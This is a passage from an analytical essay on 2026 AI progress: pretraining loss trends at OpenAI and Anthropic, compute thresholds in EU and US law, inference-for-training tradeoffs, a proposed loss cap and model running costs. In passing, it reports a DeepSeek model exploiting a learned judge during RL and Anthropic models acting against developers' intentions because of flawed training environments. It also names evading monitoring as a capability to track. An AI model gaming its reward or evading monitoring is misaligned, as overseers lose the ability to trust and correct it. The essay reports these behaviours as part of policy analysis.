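Some of the doubts concern the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Ord suspects the shape of the graph may be an artefact. It calls this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits to having used only a small amount of test text. It also raises the problem of tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the graph corrects for this. Longer tokens mean fewer predictions, but each one is harder. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 in GPT-4's units. The improvement between the two models would then be about 0.05, rather than the 0.006 shown on the graph. An error like this would make the early period look flatter than it was, and so exaggerate the break, but it couldn't produce the steep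 fall in 2026.

The choice of test text could affect the results for the later period. Raschka lists the amount of code in the training data among the dull decisions that still improve pretraining. A company that raised that amount would improve its models more on a test made of code than on everything else. If OpenAI's models wrote part of the test code, a new model trained on similar output would also predict that code better, whatever its other abilities.

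On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to the break, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's reckoning, GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. That was long enough for another very large run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its engineering problems, applied a backlog of ideas from human researchers, and then used chips it already had to build larger models. AI systems that do research needn't have been involved. gw presents this as the hypothesis other explanations have to beat, but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

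### Anthropic's losses as a comparison

If OpenAI was catching up after a failure of its own, a competitor that hadn't failed should show a smaller break. Two weeks after Pachocki's post, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The table combines both companies' figures, most of them from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post. The capability scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

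| Model | Date | Loss on the company's own test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI, unreleased | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
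| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two sets of losses aren't on the same scale, so Claude's lower losses don't mean it predicts text better than GPT. The capability scores are also biased slightly towards Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

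Anthropic's loss fell by 20% between March 2023 and April 2026. OpenAI's would have fallen by about 7% over the same three years at the early rate in METR's fit. Since April 2026, Anthropic's loss has fallen by another 5% among released models, or by 10% counting the best internal model, from November. METR's later rate implies a fall of about 10% for OpenAI over seven months. Percentages measured on different texts are only roughly comparable, because some text is inherently less predictable. Still, the companies differ more in the earlier period than in 2026. In absolute terms, Anthropic's loss has fallen between one and two times as fast since April 2026 as before, depending on whether the internal model is counted, compared with seven times for OpenAI.

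This is what gw's explanation predicts. Pretraining did stall for a time at OpenAI, whose models most people used to judge the state of the field, while Anthropic continued to improve its base models at a moderate pace. Anthropic's losses were also flat from June 2024 to February 2025, but the three versions of Claude Sonnet from that period may all come from one pretraining run. Their identical losses support Ho and Berg's assumption about Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in their estimate of the gain from reasoning.

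### Loss and compute

The falling losses don't show that labs have returned to ever larger training runs, because loss doesn't measure the size of a run. Raschka asked for OpenAI's graph to be redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but the company hasn't published those numbers.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to explain how a company can separate the contributions of compute and methods. Suppose it trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It knows from smaller experiments that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The improvement is therefore equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, with a factor of 3 from the larger run and about 3.3 from better methods. An outsider who sees only the two models' losses can't tell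 whether the company did this, kept the run at 10^25 FLOP and made its methods ten times as efficient, or used the old methods on a run ten times as large.

Even the company's own answer depends on how it does the calculation, because some methods help more in larger runs. In Davidson's example, if the company tried its 2026 methods on the old budget of 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might need only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result. The gain from methods would then be 2.5-fold, and the rest would come from using them at a larger scale.

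There is now some direct evidence from Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He later clarified that the figure includes RL (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). By comparison, Ord estimated that xAI had used about 10^26 FLOP a year earlier on Grok 4's post-training alone.

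Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that, because it says "most", the statement would still be true if the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Those models have the lowest losses, so the disclosure doesn't prove that Anthropic improved its best base models without larger runs. Kaplan goes further than McCandlish. According to 机器之心, he thinks algorithmic progress accounts for so much of the recent gains that loss is a much better guide to a model's ability than total training compute. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, although it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

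### How reasoning could improve the next base model

Kaplan's mention of synthetic data recalls Ord's loop, in which a developer trains each new model on text that the previous one could produce only by reasoning at length. Researchers call this iterated amplification and distillation. Amplification means spending extra compute to get better answers than the model gives immediately, and distillation means training a model to produce those answers directly.

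AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go, is the clearest case in which this worked. It started from random play and used no human games. Its training repeated four steps:

1. The network looked at a position, suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning.
2. A search program used those suggestions to explore 1,600 continuations, which gave a better choice of move than the network's first guess.
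3. The system played both sides of a game in this way. It recorded which moves the search had preferred in each position and who won in the end.
4. A training algorithm adjusted the network to predict the search's preferences and the winner, and the improved network then guided the next searches.

The finished system's Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. An earlier version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 with search. Distillation had therefore made a single pass through the network nearly as strong as the older system was with a large search.

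The network alone remained 2,130 Elo points weaker than the full system with search. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points below an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, so the network alone would beat the full system about once in 200,000 games. Training strengthened both, but the network never played as well alone as it did with search. If language models followed the same pattern, repeated distillation would make quick answers much better without making long thinking obsolete. Developers would still have a reason to spend heavily on inference at deployment, and the best performance would still cost far more per answer than ordinary use.

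Go also has advantages that most tasks lack. The rules settle who has won, so errors in the search eventually show up as lost games, and the system can generate as many new positions as training requires. A language model has something similar for mathematics with known answers and for code with tests. On other tasks, the amplified answer may be longer without being better, and distillation would then teach the answer's mistakes to the next model. This can happen quickly, as when DeepSeek's model began to exploit a learned judge within a few hundred steps.

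### Whether developers are doing this

Developers certainly perform single rounds of training on text written by reasoning models. DeepSeek trained both R1 and V3 partly on such text, and OpenAI may have done the same for o3. Kaplan lists synthetic data among Anthropic's main uses of compute. In every case where the details are public, the generated text went into post-training. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of it now goes into pretraining.

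A loop would also improve what models can do without thinking, the equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has found that as pretraining loss falls, models complete more tasks without writing out a chain of thought. This could happen because later base models absorbed some of their predecessors' reasoning, but better pretraining of any kind would have the same effect, so the finding doesn't distinguish a loop from cleaner data or a larger network.

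To show a loop, a company would have to publish, for several rounds in a row, the model's scores with and without long thinking and a comparison with a base model trained on the same amount of ordinary text. No company has done so. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Regular reports could show whether companies are using more compute for generated data, though not how much the data helps. It therefore remains open whether reasoning models caused part of the 2026 acceleration. The timing fits, since OpenAI had about 18 months between o1 and the break to generate and check text, but it fits gw's backlog of ordinary research equally well.

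### Whether the pretraining era ended

Base models improved at both companies in 2026, and at Anthropic they had improved for most of the time before that, so the claim that pretraining had stopped working was wrong. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI systems to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Amodei evidently considers the next base model important too, since he announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay its pretraining by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

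But pretraining alone no longer determines how fast models improve. o3 had already shown this by far outperforming GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. The best models did not improve fastest in the years when the loss fell fastest. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in capabilities to 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. When the loss began to fall seven times as fast, METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index. In late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) separated the trends by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, AI-assisted research and pretraining contributed less to Anthropic's recent acceleration than METR's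 account implies.

Scenario writers who assumed that base models would stay near the level of GPT-4 or GPT-5 therefore need to revise that assumption. Both of Ord's papers made the same assumption, and his estimates of how much progress must come from longer thinking are too high to the extent that better base models provide that progress. The older scenarios' premise still doesn't fully hold, because they treated pretraining progress and the size of the largest run as nearly the same thing. At Anthropic, the only company that has disclosed anything about both, the loss kept falling while most runs stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

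## Training-compute thresholds in law and policy

A training-compute threshold applies a rule to a model or its developer once training has used more than a set amount of computation. American lawmakers set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs stayed below, and the European Union set it at 10^25 FLOP. These laws assume, as the older scenarios did, that training compute indicates what a model can do and that regulators can find out how much a developer used.

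### The thresholds and their status

| Law | Threshold | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Developers had to report large training runs to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
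| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Public safety frameworks and incident reports | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs | Safety protocols and incident reports | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, with a planned start in January 2027 |

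The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, a category meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, shows no change to the threshold from that year's amendments, the Digital Omnibus.

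A company with such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allowed a first year without enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, order a model's recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

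The American texts contain some early answers to problems that reasoning models raise. The 2023 order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. California's law adds the compute from any later fine-tuning and RL to that of the original run. The June 2025 version of New York's bill also covered models that a developer distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law.

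### What counts as training compute

The AI Act refers to "cumulative" training compute. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page explains that this covers whatever a developer does to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Under the 2025 guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that feeds directly into changes to its parameters. This includes the compute used to train models to reason with RL, since that training changes the parameters directly.

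Under the guidelines, developers also have to count the inference compute used to generate private training data, including data they throw away. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best. By the same reasoning, a developer should count every attempt a model makes during RL, even attempts at questions so easy or so hard that the model learns nothing from them.

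DeepSeek's R1 shows how much difference this makes. For a standard language model, the guidelines approximate training compute as

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Pretraining the base model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In RL, generating a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes another 6. If the RL attempts came to 47 billion tokens, the illustrative figure used earlier, RL took about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% as much as pretraining. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, cites a much higher estimate, that post-training took about 20% of R1's compute. Even on that estimate, the total would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

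The guidelines don't count compute used for experiments that researchers run only to learn how to train more efficiently, for training separate reward models, or for training a "parent" model whose outputs a developer distils into a new one. The last exclusion could let a developer stay under the threshold while using the loop that Ord described, in which each model is trained on its predecessor's long reasoning. Suppose a company runs five rounds, each using 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate data. If it keeps training the same model, the total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the model is over the threshold. If it trains a new model in each round, the last one appears to count as only 4 × 10^24 FLOP, although it builds on all five rounds.

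The exclusion for experiments lets a company use a large amount of uncounted compute to discover a more efficient method, and then use that method to train a strong model below the threshold.

### Inference at deployment in the EU's code of practice

None of this accounting includes the compute a model uses to answer users. EU policy addresses that compute in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it commit to considering the computing resources available at inference when they assess and reduce risks. They also commit to lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define themselves. A trigger can be a date, a stage of development, or an amount of training or inference compute.

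A company could thus decide to retest a model before letting customers buy ten times as much inference compute per question. But the safety chapter applies only to models already in the systemic-risk category. Inference compute can change how closely a company examines those models, while a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP stays outside that category unless the Commission designates it.

### How much inference replaces how much training

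Ord worried about those models. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. Whether that can happen depends on how much inference compute is needed to replace a given amount of training compute, and on when extra inference stops helping.

In 2023, before there were reasoning models, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that a developer could reduce training compute by about one order of magnitude by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Ord relies on this estimate.

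*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeated the exercise with newer models. It sorted public test results into bands by training compute and by the number of tokens the model wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million to reach the same score.

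The article gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25. But its token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

Counting tokens also overstates how much compute the exchange takes, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. The next table assumes that both models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio for training, and that generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter.

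| | Model trained with 10^25 FLOP | Model trained with 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 289 billion | 91 billion |
| Tokens to reach 70% | 111,300 | 1.6 million |
| Inference compute | 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP |

The smaller model generates 14.4 times as many tokens but needs only about 4.5 times as much inference compute. In practice, developers train smaller models on more text than this ratio suggests, but the comparison changes little if they do so for both models.

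If the rate holds across the three orders of magnitude of training in Ord's example, replacing that training would take about 3,000 times as many tokens at a rate of 1.16, about 16,000 times at 1.4, and a million times at the upper end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range. Ord's figure of 10,000 is consistent with these measurements. Since a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would have about 32 times as many parameters, the smaller model would use roughly 300 times as much compute per answer as the larger one. A business with millions of customers could not afford that, but someone with a single important task could.

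The main difficulty for Ord's example is that it needs an exchange of three orders of magnitude, while Ruiloba Portilla measured an exchange of one. In every period the analysis covers, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget, so a small model that has reached its plateau can't catch up by using more tokens.

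The exchange also works less well on some of the harder tests. In 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. On SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, each increase in tokens helped the larger model about five times as much as the smaller, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks that involve using tools.

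These plateaus are weaker evidence against Ord's argument than they look, because the data cover single runs of each benchmark and leave out methods that make repeated attempts and choose among the results. When a program can check the answers, repeated attempts are the most likely way to use thousands of times more inference. The token count at which scores peak has also generally grown over time, so a plateau measured one year may not hold the next.

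The measured rate comes mostly from results in science and mathematics, and it relies on outside estimates of the training compute of closed models. The comparison also mixes models of different ages. If the smaller models that reached 70% were newer, better training methods account for part of the apparent exchange of inference for training, and the true rate is less favourable to small models. A saving of one order of magnitude is still well supported, since Ho and Berg, using another method, found about the same gain from reasoning, but nobody has shown a saving of three orders of magnitude.

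### Whether thresholds still work as a first filter

A regulator could allow for a tenfold error by setting the threshold ten times lower. But Erben and colleagues argue that a threshold doesn't need to measure ability so exactly. They recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which officials can then examine by other means. They consider training compute the best available measure for this purpose. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Training compute also rises with cost, which keeps the burden on companies that can afford it. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, the Commission can still designate it.

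Ruiloba Portilla's results support this use of thresholds, because the models with the most training compute remained the best at every token budget. But a filter also has to exclude most models, and the current threshold may soon include too many. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. The drafters of the EU's code had expected its safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Erben and colleagues therefore advised the Commission in 2025 to raise the threshold to 10^26.

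That advice looks worse after Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models, because with a threshold of 10^26 the EU would have lost its automatic authority to oversee most of them. California's law already appears not to treat those models as frontier models, although Anthropic remains subject to the law's general duties if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. The forecast for 10^26 may also prove too high, since it dates from April 2025 and companies have since found ways to build leading models with smaller training runs.

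In *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Caparelli Piochi argues that inference has already broken the link between training compute and ability. The main example is DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and matched the scores OpenAI had reported for o1. R1 fell below the EU threshold, but it doesn't show that inference made up for missing training, because both models reason at length and OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute. DeepSeek's V3, which uses the same base model without R1's long reasoning, already scored higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index, so efficient pretraining explains at least part of R1's result.

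The poster's argument is stronger for agents, which are systems that let a model take many steps towards a goal using tools such as a web browser. One task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, each with its own long reasoning. A model that looks harmless in a single answer could, if it can run code and access the web, search a network for weaknesses, try an attack and learn from the result. Ord similarly thinks that OpenAI's deep research, a research agent based on o3, may outperform a system pretrained with 10^26 FLOP, even if its own training compute is below that threshold.

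A fixed threshold can become too low or too high. It may need to rise as companies buy more chips and more models cross it than officials can examine, but it may also need to fall as better methods make dangerous abilities possible with less training. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known run, for example at one-tenth of that run's compute. A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models small, but a model could lose coverage as soon as the leading companies trained larger ones, even if its abilities were still dangerous.

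Better training methods also make it harder to detect developers who underreport their compute. The same study proposes investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, since the developer may have hidden part of the training. A model trained with a new RL method would also look suspicious, and officials would need access to the training records to determine whether the developer had hidden a training run or found a better method.

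### Lower thresholds and limits on post-training

One fix Ord considers is a second, lower threshold for models trained to use heavy inference. A rule might cover every model pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as models pretrained with more than 10^24 FLOP and then post-trained to reason at length. This would cover R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, but not the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which took about 5 × 10^23.

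Ord himself objects that the rule gives up the clear line that makes thresholds useful. Officials would have to decide which kinds of post-training count as preparation for heavy inference, and developers would have a reason to describe theirs differently. The exception would also become the norm, because nearly all leading models now reason, and regulators who already expect too many models at 10^25 would have to deal with those at 10^24 as well.

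Regulators could instead limit post-training compute directly. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed this as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP, so that developers couldn't use RL to make an existing model much more capable.

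R1 shows how hard it would be for outsiders to apply that limit. On the illustrative token count, RL took about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, well under the limit. If post-training took 20% of the total, it used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about eight times the limit. These estimates differ by a factor of nearly 60, even though R1's developer has described its training in unusual detail. Developers can also move reasoning data into pretraining, where a limit on post-training wouldn't apply.

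The EU already has a rule about later training, though the European Commission meant it to spare companies that make small adaptations. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. By Ho and Berg's estimate, training a model to reason takes well under a third, so another company could add reasoning to an open-weight model without becoming its provider. Lowering the fraction enough to prevent this would also cover a lot of ordinary fine-tuning.

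### Testing models and regulating companies

Ord also suggests that regulators rely more on tests of what models can do, and assume a large inference budget in those tests. EU law allows this because the Commission can classify a model by its capabilities, but Ord notes that SB 53 does not allow it. Caparelli Piochi would also require developers to declare the most reasoning that a customer can request in one call, and to test for dangerous abilities at that maximum as well as at lower settings. Testing several budgets makes sense because Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning can also make a model perform worse.

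The main objection is that a determined user may use more inference compute than the tester did. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing a dangerous task, and the user can recognise a success. A tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a success, while a user who makes 10,000 is almost certain to get one. Testers can partly allow for this by estimating the success rate from many attempts and extrapolating, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for mathematics problems, but extrapolation is least reliable for very rare successes.

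A declared maximum also does little to limit the use of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can choose their own budget. The poster instead proposes a disclosure in the model's documentation, which would inform users without limiting them. Even for a closed model, a limit per call doesn't restrict an agent that makes hundreds of calls. Testing requires a finished model, so it can't replace the early warning that a developer's training plans provide. Regulators would also still need a rule for choosing which models to test, and training compute is the obvious candidate.

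Another approach is to regulate companies instead of models. Ord cites a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment that examines these "entity-based" rules. Such rules suit a company that keeps its best models inside the lab, because the duties don't begin with a product's release. They could also cover a company that spends billions on experiments but keeps each training run small. SB 53 partly takes this approach through its revenue test and its requirement that large developers assess the risks of using their models internally.

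Company-level rules also need a threshold, usually revenue or research spending, and a small company with a dangerous model can fall below it. Such a company might take a strong open-weight model, train it further with RL, and then use a lot of inference compute on a few tasks. If Ord is right that inference lets smaller firms compete, this will happen more often. Adding model-level rules would cover both large companies and small ones with dangerous models, but regulators would again have to decide where to set the threshold for models.

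### A cap on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has an advantage over training compute because it measures the result of pretraining. A company that finds a method ten times as efficient can build a better model without crossing a compute threshold, but it would reach a loss limit sooner. At the recent rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain measured at OpenAI, developers would soon reach a limit set near today's level.

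Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties, which Larsen and colleagues list in their analysis for the AI Futures Project. Losses are hard to compare between companies, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular danger, loss doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues don't think the comparison problem is serious, because a third party could make one test set for everyone. They worry more that a company could raise its model's loss on purpose. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to some correct tokens, so its loss is infinite, however capable it is.

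A subtler version would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose a company makes its model give 1% of the tokens in the test one-twentieth of their proper probability. The loss on each of them would rise by the natural logarithm of 20, about 3, so the average loss would rise by about 0.03. That would move OpenAI's unreleased model from 0.732 to about 0.762, almost exactly the loss of the released GPT-6.2 Astra. Auditors could read the training code and data, or train the model briefly to recover what the company had hidden. But some cases would be hard to judge, because a company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

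Larsen and colleagues also expect better training methods to accumulate while the cap holds. If the companies relaxed the cap, or one broke it, progress could jump most of the way back to its earlier trend. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining algorithms. Even without that limit, they think a cap would do more good than harm, because the time gained is valuable and companies could extend the standard later.

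Kaplan responded for Anthropic on 4 December, welcoming the proposal but arguing that a limit based on loss alone would restrain the wrong models. For example, a cap of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, he also thinks a company could easily worsen its measured loss.

Kaplan's most important objection is that companies that can't improve their base models will put more effort into RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which its models train, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a cap on loss could slow progress and still make the resulting models more dangerous.

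Larsen and colleagues only partly address this. They treat progress outside pretraining as a reason to add further limits, but they don't consider whether the switch to RL would itself make models less safe. Ivanov estimates that a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, and companies would probably respond by working harder on the sources of progress it doesn't limit.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. 凤凰网 reports that he would combine these measures with Amodei's proposal for a waiting period after a company finishes training a new model. The three measures would catch improvements from RL that a loss cap misses. But a company can measure these things properly only once the model exists, whereas it can watch loss fall during pretraining and stop before reaching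 the limit.

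## What it costs to run advanced models

Amodei and Davidson both expected a new model to have large effects soon after its training ended, because the chips that trained it could switch to running it. How many tasks those chips can handle at once depends on a simple division:

tasks at once = computing power of the chips ÷ computing power each task needs.

A company might have a cluster that can run one million copies of a model that answers directly. If its next model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task to reach the abilities required for a scenario, then by Ord's arithmetic the same cluster can run only 10,000 copies of it.

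The difference matters most in the first months after a breakthrough. Ten thousand copies of a model that does good research would hardly affect a national economy, but they could greatly speed up the work of one AI company. A company with so few copies would probably use them for its most valuable work, including its own research, and sell little access to them. The public might therefore see almost no effect from a model that was already changing AI research.

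The factor of 100 need not apply to every task. Ord points out that a developer can spend 1,000 times as much inference on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question, whereas a larger pretrained model uses more compute on every task. If one task in 100 needs 100 times the ordinary amount of inference, the average task needs about twice as much, and the cluster handles about half as many tasks. If one task in ten needs it, the cluster handles about 9% as many. A scenario therefore has to specify which tasks require long thinking and how much the hardest ones require.

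### The price of the best results

The most famous example of expensive thinking is o3's result on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the organisers' tests of an early version of the model on 100 private puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the higher score took 57 million tokens per puzzle.

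The higher-compute setting used about 170 times as many tokens but took only about 11 times as long per puzzle (13.8 minutes instead of 1.3), because many attempts can run in parallel. The extra compute therefore reduced the number of copies that could run at once far more than it slowed each copy.

OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from the prices of other OpenAI models, and changed the estimate twice. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded the original figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles in the smaller setting, which is about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize gave no cost for the larger setting at the time. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1. *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the estimate for the larger setting had risen from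 about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro. The table applies the three prices to the token counts for the private puzzles.

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 attempts | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | About $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
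| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The number of tokens is the same in every row, so the tenfold range comes entirely from OpenAI's price lists. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle. At any of the three prices, the larger setting cost at least several hundred times as much as a person.

Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents doing software work were becoming more expensive than people. He used a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the money available for each task. He divided the money by the horizon to get an hourly cost, counting the hours a person would need for the same work. A human engineer cost $120 an hour, while the models at their cheapest ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3.

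Costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially at the frontier. If so, practical uses of agents would fall further behind METR's trend in time horizons.

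This evidence is weaker than it looks. Ord himself suspected that the cost estimates for OpenAI's models were too high, because METR had based them on o1's prices. Dividing the budget by the model's horizon also overstates the hourly cost. METR's chart uses the same maximum budget for every task, and that budget has to be large enough for tasks much longer than the horizon, because the horizon depends partly on the model's successes at those tasks.

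METR's records of individual runs suggest much lower costs. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29. For leading models, successful runs on tasks near the model's time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would cost, and that share did not rise as horizons lengthened. Counting only successes favours cheaper tasks, but the trend looks similar for most models when failures are included. On these tasks, the cost per attempt rose mainly because the tasks got longer, as Redwood Research had argued.

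Total spending has still become very large where AI is most useful. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. METR values a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models. Its researchers also often run several agents at once, according to OpenAI's September report on the same subject, so the $2,400 reflects the number of tasks as well as the cost of each.

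### The price of a fixed level of ability

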